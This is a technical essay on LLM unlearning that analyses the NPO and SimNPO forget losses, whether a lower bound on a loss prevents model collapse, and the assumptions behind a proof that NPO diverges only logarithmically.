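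To test the effect of answer length, the paper splits the Forget05 questions into halves with shorter and longer answers. After NPO, forget quality was 0.58 on the shorter half and 0.81 on the longer half. Both values are far above the 0.05 threshold, so the paper's description of NPO as ineffective on short answers is too strong. With 100 questions in each half, these p-values correspond to largest gaps of about 0.11 and 0.09 between the cumulative curves of the unlearned and retrained models, and the difference between those gaps amounts to two questions in a hundred.

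A relearning test gives somewhat better support. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models for up to three epochs on a fifth of the forget set. NPO's forget quality fell more when that fifth consisted of the shortest answers than when it was chosen at random, which suggests that NPO had removed the short answers less thoroughly. SimNPO's forget quality held up in both cases.

To test memorization, they again split Forget05 in half but fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on only one half, along with the retain set. They then used each method to unlearn both halves.

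| Score | Before unlearning | After NPO | After SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget quality, memorized half | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Forget quality, unseen half | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Model utility | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

This gap is far larger than the one for length. NPO failed on the half that the model had memorized, while giving up more utility than SimNPO did. The test is artificial, because the starting model had never seen the other half of the forget set and so had nothing there to forget. The retrained model hadn't seen that half either, so the two models' truth ratios on it should have been similar, but forget quality was only 0.01 before unlearning began. Training on the memorized half must have changed how the model treated similar questions about authors it had never seen.

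### Does a higher reference probability mean a smaller weight?

Fan and colleagues use the formula for W to explain the memorization result. Because π_ref^β is in the denominator, NPO gives a smaller weight to a memorized answer, which has a high π_ref. Yang and colleagues similarly reason that the penalty is weak where π_ref is high.

This holds only for two answers with the same current probability π_θ. Each answer starts at its own reference probability, so every weight W starts at 1 and then depends only on how far the answer's log-likelihood has fallen. If a memorized answer starts at a log-likelihood of −2 and an unseen one at −60, both have a weight of 0.54 after losing 10 nats, although one is now at −12 and the other at −70.

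A better explanation is that W measures distance from the starting point, while success depends on distance to the retrained model. Suppose the retrained model would give both answers a log-probability of about −60. The memorized answer has to fall by 58 nats to get there, and with β = 0.1 its weight shrinks to 0.006 as it falls. The unseen answer is already at about −60, but NPO begins by pushing it down at full strength. This produces the imbalance that Fan and colleagues saw, even though the initial weights are equal.

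The factor 1 − p, which is separate from W, also slows the start of unlearning on memorized answers. A memorized token at p = 0.99 starts with a push of 0.01, compared with 0.9 for a token at p = 0.1. Gradient ascent has the same slow start on memorized answers, but its push on them never fades afterwards.

A long answer has more token gradients to add up, and Fan and colleagues estimate that the number of steps NPO needs to forget an answer is inversely proportional to its length. They assume, for simplicity, that the average log-probability per token responds to updates in the same way for every answer. The estimate best describes the early part of a run, while W is still large.

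In the same model with β = 0.1, the log-probability per token at first falls faster for a 100-token answer than for a 20-token one. By the time both have lost about 0.4 nats per token, W is 0.04 for the long answer and 0.64 for the short one, and from then on the short answer has lost more per token. Whether NPO neglects short or long answers can therefore depend on how long it runs. We can't tell from forget quality which it neglected on Forget05, because the score falls both when a model has forgotten too little and when it has forgotten too much.

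### The Markov chain experiment

Fan and colleagues also tested their account on artificial sequences, where they could control length and memorization separately. They generated the sequences from Markov chains with ten states, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Sequences in the retain set moved mostly among states 1 to 3. The forget set had two parts, one moving mostly among states 4 to 6 and the other among states 7 to 9. Each chain had a 20% chance of moving to a state outside its group.

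The experiment used a small four-layer version of GPT-2, trained on 10,000 retain sequences and 5,000 from each part of the forget set, then put through 50 unlearning steps. Because the true transition probabilities were known, forgetting and damage could be measured directly as the KL divergence between those probabilities and the model's predictions.

In one experiment, part of the forget set had sequences of 20 states and the rest had sequences of 5. To forget the short sequences as fully as a retrained model, NPO had to sacrifice more performance on the retain set than SimNPO did. This is good evidence of a length imbalance, but weak evidence that the reference model causes it. A sequence of 20 states contributes four times as many token gradients as a sequence of 5, so plain gradient ascent on summed log-likelihoods would have the same imbalance without a reference model.

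In the other, more informative experiment, all sequences had 20 states, and Fan and colleagues left the second part of the forget set out of the initial training, so the model had memorized only the first part. For the same damage on the retain set, NPO left a larger gap between the two parts than SimNPO did. Dividing by length cannot explain this result, because it does not change which examples get more weight when all sequences are the same length. The methods still differed in their effective β, which was 1.0 for NPO and 4/20 = 0.2 for SimNPO, but Fan and colleagues had tuned both by grid search. The result fits the view that measuring each answer against its own starting point causes the imbalance.

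### SimNPO

Simply deleting π_ref from W would not help, since the weight would then be constant and NPO would turn back into gradient ascent. Fan and colleagues instead borrowed from SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model and averages the log-likelihood over tokens. With its optional margin term set to zero, as they recommend, their loss is

L_SimNPO = −(2/β) E[log σ(−(β/|y|) log π_θ(y|x))],

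where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. This is the NPO loss with log π_θ/|y| in the place of R. In effect, the reference is now an imaginary model that gives every answer a probability of 1. The gradient weight becomes

W′ = (1/|y|) · 2p̄^β/(1 + p̄^β), where p̄ = π_θ(y|x)^(1/|y|)

is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It depends on how likely the answer is now, so a memorized answer has a larger weight from the first step. At β = 2.5, which is within the range that Fan and colleagues tried, a 20-token answer with p̄ = 0.9 gets about nine times the weight of one with p̄ = 0.3. In their measurements on Forget05, SimNPO favoured short answers during the first two epochs and then evened out, whereas NPO's weights began nearly uniform and spread apart later.

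SimNPO drops NPO's reference model and divides by length, and the division helps even without the logistic weight. As β goes to zero, SimNPO becomes gradient ascent with each example's loss divided by its length. Combined with a retain loss, this method had much better forget quality on Forget05 than ordinary gradient ascent with a retain loss. Part of SimNPO's advantage over NPO on TOFU may therefore have little to do with dropping the reference model.

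Removing π_ref also has a drawback in principle. SimNPO gives the most weight to answers that are currently likely under the model, but some forget-set answers, such as a stock phrase about an author's love of storytelling, would also be likely under a retrained model. Neither SimNPO nor NPO can distinguish a memorized sentence from a merely predictable one. NPO starts with a weight of 1 on both, but its weight on each shrinks toward zero after a fixed fall in log-likelihood.

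### One weight for every token

Yang and colleagues raise a different objection in *CALIBURN* (2026). NPO and SimNPO both apply one weight to the whole sequence, so neither can give more weight to the tokens that carry the unwanted knowledge than to the tokens around them.

They illustrate this with the probabilities of individual tokens after unlearning the Harry Potter books. Of the 14 tokens they picked as related to the series, NPO changed the probabilities of seven by less than 5%. The probability of "Snape" fell by 0.6% and that of "Ron" did not fall, although the main token of "Voldemort" lost nearly all of its probability. Meanwhile, the probability of "the" fell by 38% and that of "a" by 53%. Their own method cut "Snape" by 90% and "Ron" by 27%, though it cut "a" by about as much as NPO did. The tokens were hand-picked, and some of the contrast arises because NPO had forgotten less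 overall in the main comparison.

*CALIBURN* gives each token the weight βp^β/(p^β + (1 − p)^β), where p is the token's current probability, and then averages over the answer. With β = 2, a token at p = 0.9 gets a weight of 1.98 and a token at p = 0.1 gets 0.02.

In an ablation (a test that removes one component at a time), using a single weight for the whole answer impaired forgetting more than using a fixed reference model. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to forget Harry Potter using 132 short questions and answers. The full method lowered the model's score for knowledge of the books from 40.0 to 0.7. The score fell only to 21.2 when they restored the fixed reference model but kept separate token weights, and only to 35.0 when they kept the new reference term but used one weight for the whole answer. General knowledge scores stayed within 1.4 points of the original in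 all three runs.

The objection applies to the NPO loss as Zhang and colleagues wrote it, but one can easily apply the same weight to separate tokens. Wang and colleagues had done so a year earlier, multiplying each token's gradient by

w_i = 2p_i^β/(p_i^β + p_{ref,i}^β),

where p_i and p_{ref,i} are the current and original probabilities of token i. On Forget05 with Llama-2-7B and a KL penalty, this lowered extraction strength on the forgotten answers to 0.02, compared with 0.08 for NPO, and kept it at 0.50 on retained answers, compared with 0.17. By TOFU's own measure the result was worse. Forget quality was about 10⁻¹⁴, no better than before unlearning, while NPO reached about 5 × 10⁻⁵. Token weights seem to help if the aim is to erase an answer without harming others, but in this test they did not bring the model closer to the retrained one.

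*Unlearning What Matters* (2026) tries to identify which tokens matter. It treats the part of each token's gradient that does not serve forgetting as noise, and proves an upper bound on the total noise. When the weights are concentrated on a few critical tokens, the bound grows with the number of those tokens instead of the length of the whole answer. This holds only if the noise from different tokens is nearly uncorrelated, because the bound also contains a factor of 1 + ρ(T − 1), where T is the answer's length and ρ limits the correlation. An upper bound cannot prove that uniform weights are noisier in any particular case.

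*Learning What to Forget* (2026) trains a scorer to rate the tokens, then multiplies the current model's token log-probabilities by those ratings inside NPO's log-ratio. It leaves the reference term unchanged, so the log-ratio is generally no longer zero at the start. Take a 20-token answer in which two factual tokens have probability 0.5 and the rest have probability 1. If the scorer puts all the weight on those two tokens, the log-ratio starts at −12.5, and at β = 0.1 the answer's gradient weight is down to 0.45 before any unlearning.

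## What a lower bound on the loss does and does not guarantee

The fading gradient weight W is one of two reasons usually given for NPO's stability. The other concerns the value of the loss itself:

1. The gradient ascent loss has no lower bound.
2. The NPO loss never falls below 0.
3. Therefore, NPO does not collapse.

Few people say outright that a lower bound on the loss rules out collapse. Zhang and colleagues offer the bound as part of the intuition for expecting stability, and Fan and colleagues write that it "helps prevent catastrophic collapse". The idea that a bound helps is also common in work on other forget losses. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) credits the bound on its own loss with preventing instability and divergence. *BLADE* (2026) proves that its loss is bounded and gives this as one reason it avoids collapse.

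Both premises are true, but the conclusion also requires that a model cannot collapse while lowering a loss that has a lower bound, which is false. Suppose the forget set contains a single example. Because W is always positive, both methods move the weights along exactly the same path when the steps are very small, though NPO takes longer. If gradient ascent makes the model collapse at some point on that path, NPO will make it collapse at the same point, given enough time. With several examples, the paths can differ.

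### How far the loss can fall

Every log-ratio R starts at 0, so the NPO loss starts at (2/β) ln 2, or 13.9 at β = 0.1. Since the loss cannot go below 0, it can fall by at most this amount.

Most of the possible decrease in the NPO loss happens early. At β = 0.1, half of it has occurred once an answer's log-likelihood has fallen by 8.8 nats, 90% after 26 nats and 99% after 50. Over the same 50 nats, the gradient ascent loss falls by 50, and it can keep falling without limit.

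The weight W is the derivative of the loss with respect to R, so the budget is the area under the curve of W from R = −∞ to R = 0. Because this area is finite, W must eventually shrink toward 0 as R falls, but the bound does not determine when. At β = 10⁻⁶, the NPO loss still has a lower bound of 0, but its budget is about 1.4 million. W stays above 0.99 until an answer has lost 20,000 nats, so in any real run this loss would behave like gradient ascent.

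### How far the weights can move

The budget does limit how far the weights can travel. The argument is simplest for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become very small, where dθ/dt = −∇L. The loss then falls at the rate

dL/dt = −‖∇L‖².

Integrating from time 0 to time T gives

∫ ‖∇L‖² dt = L(0) − L(T) ≤ (2/β) ln 2.

The speed of the weights is ‖∇L‖, so the distance they cover is at most the integral of ‖∇L‖. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

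‖θ(T) − θ(0)‖ ≤ ∫ ‖∇L‖ dt ≤ √(T · ∫ ‖∇L‖² dt) ≤ √(T · (2/β) ln 2).

At β = 0.1, the weights can move at most about 3.7√T, which is 37 at T = 100 and 372 at T = 10,000. Training a hundred times longer raises this limit tenfold, whereas gradient ascent on a softmax classifier moves the weights about a hundred times as far.

This bound holds for any differentiable model, including a transformer, and assumes nothing about the data. Because it is so general, it is loose. For logistic regression, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance grows only logarithmically. The bound applies to plain gradient flow but not to AdamW, which rescales the gradients. It limits how far the parameters move, but even a small move in a bad direction can ruin a model.

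*Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026) uses the step-by-step version of the same argument for ordinary gradient descent. If a loss keeps decreasing and cannot go below 0, the squared gradients have a finite sum, so the gradients must come arbitrarily close to zero. The weights may still not converge. For example, steps of length 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have squares that add up to about 1.64, but the lengths themselves have an infinite sum.

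### No minimum to settle in

NPO's weights may never converge. The loss reaches 0 only if the forgotten answer has probability 0, but a softmax with finite scores gives every token a positive probability. If the model can push the probabilities of all the forgotten answers toward 0 together, the loss can get arbitrarily close to 0, but no finite weights reach it. The gradient weakens but keeps pointing the same way, so the model keeps drifting. Zhang and colleagues consider some divergence "necessary and perhaps unavoidable" because unlearning is meant to undo earlier training. They object mainly to how fast gradient ascent diverges.

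The NPO loss does not reach its minimum at the retrained model. In the earlier example, the memorized answer's log-likelihood has to fall from −2 to about −60 to match the retrained model. With β = 0.1, the NPO loss at −60 is 0.06, and it keeps falling as the log-likelihood drops further.

*BLADE* shows that a forget loss can have a minimum that training can reach. Its loss raises the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, a measure of how evenly probability is spread across tokens, up to a chosen fraction of the maximum. Once a prediction reaches that target, its loss is 0 and stops pushing the entropy higher.

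### What changes with a retain loss

The retain loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, so it is also never negative, and NPO plus a retain loss has a lower bound of 0. This bound also limits the damage, as measured by the retain loss L_RT. Let λ be the weight on L_RT. If training never raises the total loss above its starting value, any rise in λL_RT must be offset by at least as large a fall in the NPO loss, so L_RT can rise by at most (2/(βλ)) ln 2.

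At β = 0.1 and λ = 1, a retained answer can therefore lose at most 13.9 nats of log-probability on average. Spread evenly over 20 tokens, that loss would halve the probability of each. This guarantee is loose, and it depends on summing the retain loss over tokens. If the code averages over tokens instead, the limit becomes 13.9 nats per token, which is useless in practice because each token's probability could fall by a factor of about a million. The guarantee also covers only the average over the retain set, so a single answer can lose more.

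Gradient ascent plus a retain loss generally has no such limit. The total loss still falls if the forgotten answers lose 100 nats of log-probability while the retained ones lose 90. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) cites earlier findings that the ascent term tends to dominate the updates, and *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) attributes the gibberish that appears even with a retain loss to the missing bound. In a small classification experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the KL divergence from the retrained model on the retain set kept growing under gradient ascent plus a retain loss, but rose slowly and levelled off under NPO plus a retain loss.

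Still, a loss with no lower bound need not lead to collapse in practice. Klochkov (2025), in *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models*, trained Llama-2-7B to forget the news articles in MUSE, with a KL penalty computed on ordinary web text. The gradient ascent and NPO runs ended almost level:

| Score | Before unlearning | Gradient ascent + KL | NPO + KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about forgotten articles | 64.2 | 51.2 | 51.1 |
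| Questions about retained articles | 55.2 | 50.7 | 50.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 40.0 | 38.0 | 39.1 |

Klochkov stopped each run after a few epochs, once word-for-word recall had dropped to the retrained model's level. In a run that short, the lack of a lower bound on the loss has little time to cause harm.

A retain loss can also supply the minimum that NPO lacks, because NPO's gradient shrinks and the retain gradient can then balance it. But they may balance before the model has forgotten enough. Yin and colleagues tested fourteen methods, including NPO, on three sizes of Llama 3 model. At the most uncertain point of each forgotten answer, they measured the margin, which is the gap in log-probability between the right token and its strongest competitor. In 41 of the 42 combinations, the final margin was above the retrained model's, so the models still favoured the forgotten token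 too much. Fine-tuning on 20 forgotten examples then restored much of the other forgotten material.

They explain this with a theorem about local minima of a forget loss plus a retain loss. The theorem assumes that the retain loss keeps the odds of the forgotten tokens above some floor. For NPO, they motivate this assumption by the fading of its push to lower those odds. In 34 of the 42 combinations, the measured odds were high enough to support the conclusion directly. The one exception to the pattern was gradient ascent plus a retain loss on the largest model, which fell below the retrained model's margin only by collapsing. On the two smaller models, the same unbounded loss stopped above that margin, like the others.

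### A broken model can have a low loss

The NPO loss depends only on the probabilities of the forgotten answers. A model that assigns equal probability to all 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary outputs pure noise, and it gives any 20-token answer a log-likelihood of −207. For the answer that started at −2, this model's NPO loss at β = 0.1 is about 0.00000002, which is lower than the 0.06 of the retrained model that unlearning is supposed to imitate.

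Real runs show milder versions of this, even though the loss is bounded below throughout training. In one of Klochkov's hand-picked samples, the NPO model continued a forgotten news article with only a row of asterisks, but it correctly answered a question about another forgotten article. In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, NPO's model utility on Forget05 fell from 0.76 to 0.11.

### Other bounded losses

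Many other losses have a lower bound of 0. Two simple ones are the probability p itself and −log(1 − p), which Klochkov calls the negative log-unlikelihood. The table compares them for a one-token answer that starts at p = 0.99. The last four columns give the factor by which each loss multiplies the gradient-ascent gradient.

| Loss | Most it can fall | At p = 0.99 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.01 | At p = 10⁻⁶ |
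|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log p (gradient ascent) | no limit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| NPO, β = 0.1 | 13.9 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| −log(1 − p) | 4.6 | 99 | 1 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ |
| p | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ |

All three bounded losses approach 0 as p does, but they differ greatly in how strongly they push p down as it falls. When p reaches one in a million, NPO at this β still pushes 40% as hard as gradient ascent, while the other two barely push at all.

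Klochkov introduced −log(1 − p) for high p, where the factor of 99 makes up for the slow start of gradient ascent and NPO on memorized tokens. However, this loss grows without limit as p approaches 1. *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) uses −log(1 − (1 − ε)p) with a small positive ε, which also caps the loss at −log ε. It credits the lower bound of 0 with preventing gradient explosion, but the factor in the table controls the gradient at low p, and a lower bound alone does not determine that factor.

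A loss can have a lower bound and still fail to make the model forget. One example is p, the probability of a whole answer, which cannot fall below 0. For a 100-token answer with a probability of 0.9 per token, p is about 0.00003. The gradient of p is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by p, so with plain gradient descent the model would hardly change, and would neither collapse nor forget the answer.

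Wang and colleagues multiply each token's gradient by p^α, where p is the token's probability. The result is the gradient of p^α/α, which has a lower bound of 0 for every positive α. The method minimizes p itself when α = 1 and becomes gradient ascent when α = 0. They prefer small values, and found that even α = 0.1 was enough for the gain in forgetting to outweigh the harm to other abilities. NPO's weight W shrinks in much the same way, since it is roughly proportional to π_θ^β once an answer has become very unlikely.

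### Preference training as a test

DPO's loss also has a lower bound of 0, but training with DPO and related methods can still ruin a model. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the bound does not prevent the overuse of "I don't know" described earlier. *Antislop* (2025), which trains models to avoid overused phrases, reports that Google's gemma-3-12b deteriorated substantially under DPO once it ranked more than about 40% of the training pairs correctly. Raising β to 1.0 reduced the damage but made the model worse at avoiding the phrases.

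The most thorough test comes from Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*. They trained Llama-2-7B on 5,383 lists of four responses to driving situations, ranked by how serious the physical consequences would be. Their main loss, which is never negative, extends the pairwise comparison to whole lists, scores each response by its average log-probability per token, and uses no reference model.

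After training, the model scored well on the usual measure, putting the best response first in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists. But when asked to write, it mostly repeated a single obscure token, "textt". That token gained 89% of the probability that other tokens lost during training, and 96% of the samples were degenerate. Li and colleagues repeated the training on 17 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and 14 collapsed within six times the original number of steps. Full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B failed in the same way as training small added matrices (LoRA adapters).

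They trace the collapse to what they call a common-mode offset. During training, the model's final internal representation shifts by nearly the same vector at every position, for every prompt, and for both good and bad responses. In the four collapsed runs they examined, this shift alone lowered the scores of both kinds of response by 15 to 65 nats per token, but changed the gap between them by less than 3. A ranking loss depends only on the gap, so it does little to prevent the shift. The shift also raises the score of some token at every position, until that token scores higher than the sensible ones.

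There is good evidence that the shift causes the collapse. Adding it to an untrained copy of the base model made the same token dominate on every held-out prompt, while random shifts of the same size did not. In a collapsed model, subtracting half of the shift's effect on the token scores cut the share of degenerate samples from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts.

However, ordinary DPO did not collapse. Li and colleagues compared losses on a general set of preference pairs, again with Llama-2-7B. They calculated each loss's "demand", the gap per token at which its gradient weight is nearly zero (about 1% of the starting value).

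| Loss | Demand, nats per token | Degenerate samples, usual training | Three times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 42 | 99% | not run |
| Per-token ranking with a reference model | 42 | 99% | 99% |
| SimPO | 2.4 | 0.7% | 28% |
| SimPO, all weights trained | 2.4 | 0.7% | 80% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.3 | 3% | 1% |

Every loss in the table has a lower bound of 0, yet the trained models range from intact to useless. Adding a reference model did not help. The outcome depended on how soon the loss's downward push on the response's probability faded. DPO sums log-probabilities over the whole response, so a small change per token is enough to bring the loss close to 0. Most of these runs started from base models without instruction tuning and used one random seed. When training started from an instruction-tuned model, SimPO did not cause collapse onto a single token even with three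 times the training, although the quality of the text fell.

*ECHO* shows that a bounded loss does not by itself prevent collapse, but it does not show that NPO collapses, since Li and colleagues didn't test NPO. Their mechanism would also have to work differently in NPO. In a ranking loss, a shift common to all responses cancels between the good and bad ones, so it doesn't change the loss. NPO's loss uses only the bad response, so a shift that makes every answer less likely lowers the loss directly, and training would continue to favor that shift until W became small.

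Applying the same 1% criterion to W gives an estimate of when that happens. At β = 0.1, the total fall is 50 nats. For a response of 182 tokens, the average in Li and colleagues' general preference data, this is 0.3 nats per token, the same as DPO. For a 20-token answer it is 2.5 nats per token, close to SimPO, whose samples began to repeat only with longer training. The comparison is rough, because NPO's figure is a fall in one answer's likelihood while the DPO and SimPO figures are gaps between two answers, but it suggests that the bound protects short answers much less than long ones.

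## The proof that NPO diverges exponentially more slowly

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for logistic regression, gradient ascent moves the model away from its starting point in proportion to the number of training steps t, while NPO moves it roughly in proportion to log t. This result is much stronger than the general square-root limit and is the formal basis for their claim that NPO approaches collapse exponentially more slowly.

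### What the theorem states

Logistic regression is a classifier with two labels, 0 and 1. It takes the dot product of an input vector x and a weight vector θ to get the logit θ·x, and gives label 1 the probability σ(θ·x). The logit is the logarithm of the odds of label 1, so a logit of 0 means even odds and a logit of 4.6 means a probability of 99%.

The forget set contains n inputs x₁, …, xₙ of dimension d, each with a label. Starting from the same weights θ₀, one copy of the model minimizes L_GA and another minimizes L_NPO, both by gradient descent with step size η. The theorem assumes that:

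- there are no more forget examples than dimensions (n ≤ d), and no forget input is a linear combination of the others;
- the inputs are nearly orthogonal, with |x_i·x_j| ≤ C₀/n for every pair and some small constant C₀;
- the length of every input lies between two positive bounds, b_x and B_x, and the length of θ₀ is at most B_θ;
- every step uses the whole forget set, and the loss has no retain term;
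- for NPO, η is at most 1.

Let D(t) be the distance the model has moved after t steps. Then, for every t ≥ 1,

gradient ascent: C₁ηt/√n ≤ D(t) ≤ C₂ηt/√n

NPO: (√n/β) log(1 + C₃ηt/n) ≤ D(t) ≤ (√n/β) log(1 + C₄ηt/n).

The constants depend on the length bounds, and for NPO also on β, but not on t, n or d.

The distance is the length of the vector X(θ_t − θ₀), where the rows of the matrix X are the forget inputs. Entry i of this vector is b_i = x_i·(θ_t − θ₀), the change in the logit of example i, so

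D(t) = √(b₁² + … + bₙ²).

D therefore measures how far the model's outputs on the forget set have moved. If every logit moves by 10, D is 10√n, which is why the theorem has factors of √n. Up to constants, a typical logit moves by ηt/n under gradient ascent and by (1/β) log(1 + ηt/n) under NPO.

"Exponentially" refers to the number of steps needed to move each logit by an amount b. This number is proportional to b for gradient ascent and grows like e^(βb) for NPO.

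### The rate for a single example

The same behaviour appears in a one-example version that can be solved exactly if we assume that the gradient of the answer's log-likelihood has a constant length g. This assumption is nearly true in logistic regression and the softmax classifier once the label has become improbable.

Let u = −R be the fall in log-likelihood since unlearning began. With very small steps, the weights move at velocity −W∇log π_θ, so the log-likelihood falls at the rate Wg². For gradient ascent, W = 1 and

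u = g²t,

where t is now the step size times the number of steps. For NPO, W = 2/(1 + e^(βu)), so

du/dt = 2g²/(1 + e^(βu)).

Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^(βu) and integrating from u = 0 gives

u + (e^(βu) − 1)/β = 2g²t.

The table shows how long each method takes at β = 0.1 and g = 1.

| Fall in log-likelihood, nats | Time under gradient ascent | Time under NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.1 |
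| 10 | 10 | 14 |
| 20 | 20 | 42 |
| 50 | 50 | 762 |
| 100 | 100 | 110,000 |

At first, NPO lowers the log-likelihood almost as fast as gradient ascent. For a small reduction u, it takes about 1 + βu/4 times as long, or 5% longer for the first 2 nats. Later the exponential term dominates, and each tenfold increase in time lowers the log-likelihood by about another (ln 10)/β, or 23 nats. After 100, 1,000 and 10,000 time units, NPO has lowered the log-likelihood by 29, 53 and 76 nats, while gradient ascent has lowered it by 100, 1,000 and 10,000.

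NPO still never stops, because log t has no limit.

The slowdown makes the stopping time matter much less. The log-likelihood of the memorized answer from earlier had to fall by 58 nats to match the retrained model. Gradient ascent is within 10 nats of that target only between times 48 and 68, while NPO is within 10 nats of it from about 630 to 4,500. Training three times as long as needed overshoots the target by 116 nats with gradient ascent, but may still end close to it with NPO.

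### From one example to many

With several examples, an update for one also changes the logits of the others. Most of the proof consists of controlling these side effects.

For a forget example with label y_i, let p_i be the model's current probability for that label. The gradient of its log-likelihood is

(2y_i − 1)(1 − p_i)x_i,

where the factor 2y_i − 1 is +1 for label 1 and −1 for label 0. Every gradient is a multiple of a forget input, so the total change in the weights is always a weighted sum of forget inputs. Taking the inner product of an update with x_i shows what happens to that example's logit:

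b_i(t+1) = b_i(t) − (η/n) Σ_j (x_i·x_j)(2y_j − 1)(1 − p_j)W_j.

The term with j = i comes from example i itself and has size ‖x_i‖²(1 − p_i)W_i. The other terms come from forgetting the other examples. Because the x_i are nearly orthogonal, these other terms sum to less than half the size of the j = i term, so each step moves the logit in the right direction by between half and one and a half times the size of that term.

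For gradient ascent, all the W_j equal 1. The bounds on the lengths of θ₀ and the inputs limit the model's initial confidence, so 1 − p_i is initially at least some positive constant. It then grows toward 1 as the model forgets, so each example's push on its own logit stays between two positive constants. By induction, every logit moves by an amount of order η/n at every step, which gives linear growth.

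For NPO, Zhang and colleagues first work out how W depends on the logit. If a label's log-odds start at s and fall by |b|, its probability is multiplied by a factor between e^(−|b|) and (1 + e^s)e^(−|b|). W is roughly this factor raised to the power β, so it lies between two constant multiples of e^(−β|b|). An example's logit therefore moves by (η/n)e^(−β|b|) per step, up to constants.

They compare this recurrence with a differential equation. For an example with label 1, b is negative and the equation is

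b′ = −c e^(βb), with b(0) = 0.

Under this equation, e^(−βb) grows at the constant rate cβ, so the solution is

b(t) = −(1/β) log(1 + cβt).

The logit falls faster than the curve given by one value of c, proportional to η/n, and more slowly than the curve given by a larger value, so its path lies between the two. The argument for label 0 is the same with the sign of b reversed.

The side effects are harder to control than in gradient ascent, because each example's own push now shrinks toward zero. If one example's weight had fallen to 0.01 while another's was still 0.9, a modest side effect from the second could outweigh the first example's own push. The induction rules this out by also proving that every |b_i| stays within a constant of (1/β) log(1 + ηt/n), so the weights and the side effects all shrink together.

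The constants can leave a wide gap between the two NPO bounds. If their values of c differ by a factor of 10, the curves end up 23 logit units apart at β = 0.1. The theorem therefore determines the shape of the growth curve much more precisely than its height. The proof has a few small errors, such as a missing factor of 2 in W, but they affect only the constants.

### From logits to collapse

D measures only the logits of the forget examples, but in this setting it also limits how much the model can change on other inputs. The updates are sums of nearly orthogonal forget inputs, so the length of the weight change θ_t − θ₀ is within a constant factor of D. The logit of any other input z changes by at most ‖z‖ times that length. Under NPO, the changes to the logits of retained inputs, which are what matter for collapse, can therefore also grow only logarithmically.

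NPO's slower divergence can still do a lot of harm. In the one-example version with unit inputs, if a retained input has an inner product of 0.3 with the forgotten one, its logit changes 0.3 times as much. After 1,000 time units, the retained input's logit has changed by 300 under gradient ascent and about 16 under NPO. A change of 16 still multiplies or divides the odds of a label by several million.

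### More than a smaller learning rate

Gradient ascent can also diverge at a logarithmic rate, simply by shrinking its step size in proportion to 1/t. The total distance then grows like 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t, which is roughly log t. The rate alone therefore gives NPO no advantage over gradient ascent with a suitable learning-rate schedule.

The proof shows that each forget example's logit separately stays close to the same logarithmic curve, which is stronger than the theorem's main claim. A learning-rate schedule, by contrast, slows every example by the same factor, so the examples that gradient ascent forgets fastest stay just as far ahead.

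Suppose two examples have orthogonal inputs, one twice as long as the other, and again treat their gradients as constant. The example with the longer input has a gradient twice as long, so gradient ascent lowers its log-likelihood four times as fast. When the slower example has fallen by 50 nats, the faster one has fallen by 200, whatever the learning-rate schedule. With NPO at β = 0.1, the faster example has fallen by only 64 nats when the slower one has fallen by 50. The distance D is then 81 instead of 206, although the slower example is equally forgotten.

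With only one forget example, this advantage disappears, and gradient ascent with a suitable schedule matches NPO exactly.

### What the assumptions do

Near-orthogonality is the most important assumption, and it makes the first one redundant. With C₀ as small as the proof requires, each input's squared length exceeds the sum of the absolute values of its inner products with all the others. A matrix of inner products with this property is invertible, so the inputs are linearly independent and there cannot be more inputs than dimensions.

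Without this assumption, the model can initially become more confident about a label it is supposed to forget. Suppose two unit inputs have an inner product of 0.5 and opposite labels, and the model gives those labels probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. The first example's own push is only 0.01, while the second example pushes the first's prediction in the opposite direction by 0.5 × 0.99, or about 0.5. Linear growth can also fail completely. If the forget set contains the same input with both labels and the model initially gives each label a probability of 0.5, the two gradients cancel and neither method changes the model.

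The condition is very strict. For gradient ascent with unit inputs and initial logits of up to 4.6, the argument requires C₀ to be about 0.005. With 200 forget examples, this means no two inputs can have an inner product above 0.000025. Random unit vectors have inner products of about 1/√d, so they would need more than a billion dimensions to meet this condition. The proof has to allow for all the side effects pushing in the same direction, though in practice many would cancel.

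The conclusion probably holds more widely than the theorem. Zhang and colleagues' small classification experiment showed the contrast they expected between the two methods even though it violated the assumption that n ≤ d, with 200 forget examples and only 128 trainable weights. The experiment therefore did not test the theorem under its own conditions.

The lower bound on input length ensures that each example can be forgotten, because if x_i were zero, its logit would be zero whatever the weights were. The upper bound limits how far a single step can move a logit.

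The bound on θ₀ limits the model's initial confidence, which matters because gradient ascent starts slowly on well-memorized examples. For a single unit input, solving the equation of motion without assuming a constant gradient shows that lowering the label's probability from 0.99 to 0.5 takes about 103 time units, while going from 0.5 to 0.01 takes only 5.6. Starting from 0.999999, reaching 0.5 would take about a million. Without a limit on initial confidence, gradient ascent could spend an arbitrarily long time hardly moving, and no fixed C₁ would work.

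However, bounding the length of θ₀ is a poor way to express this limit. θ₀ must have a length of at least 65 to give 200 orthogonal unit inputs a logit of 4.6 each. The constants in the proof contain e^(B_xB_θ), which would then be about 10²⁸, so the bounds would be useless for a model that had memorized its forget set. The proof uses B_θ only to bound the initial logits, so assuming a bound on those directly would fix the problem.

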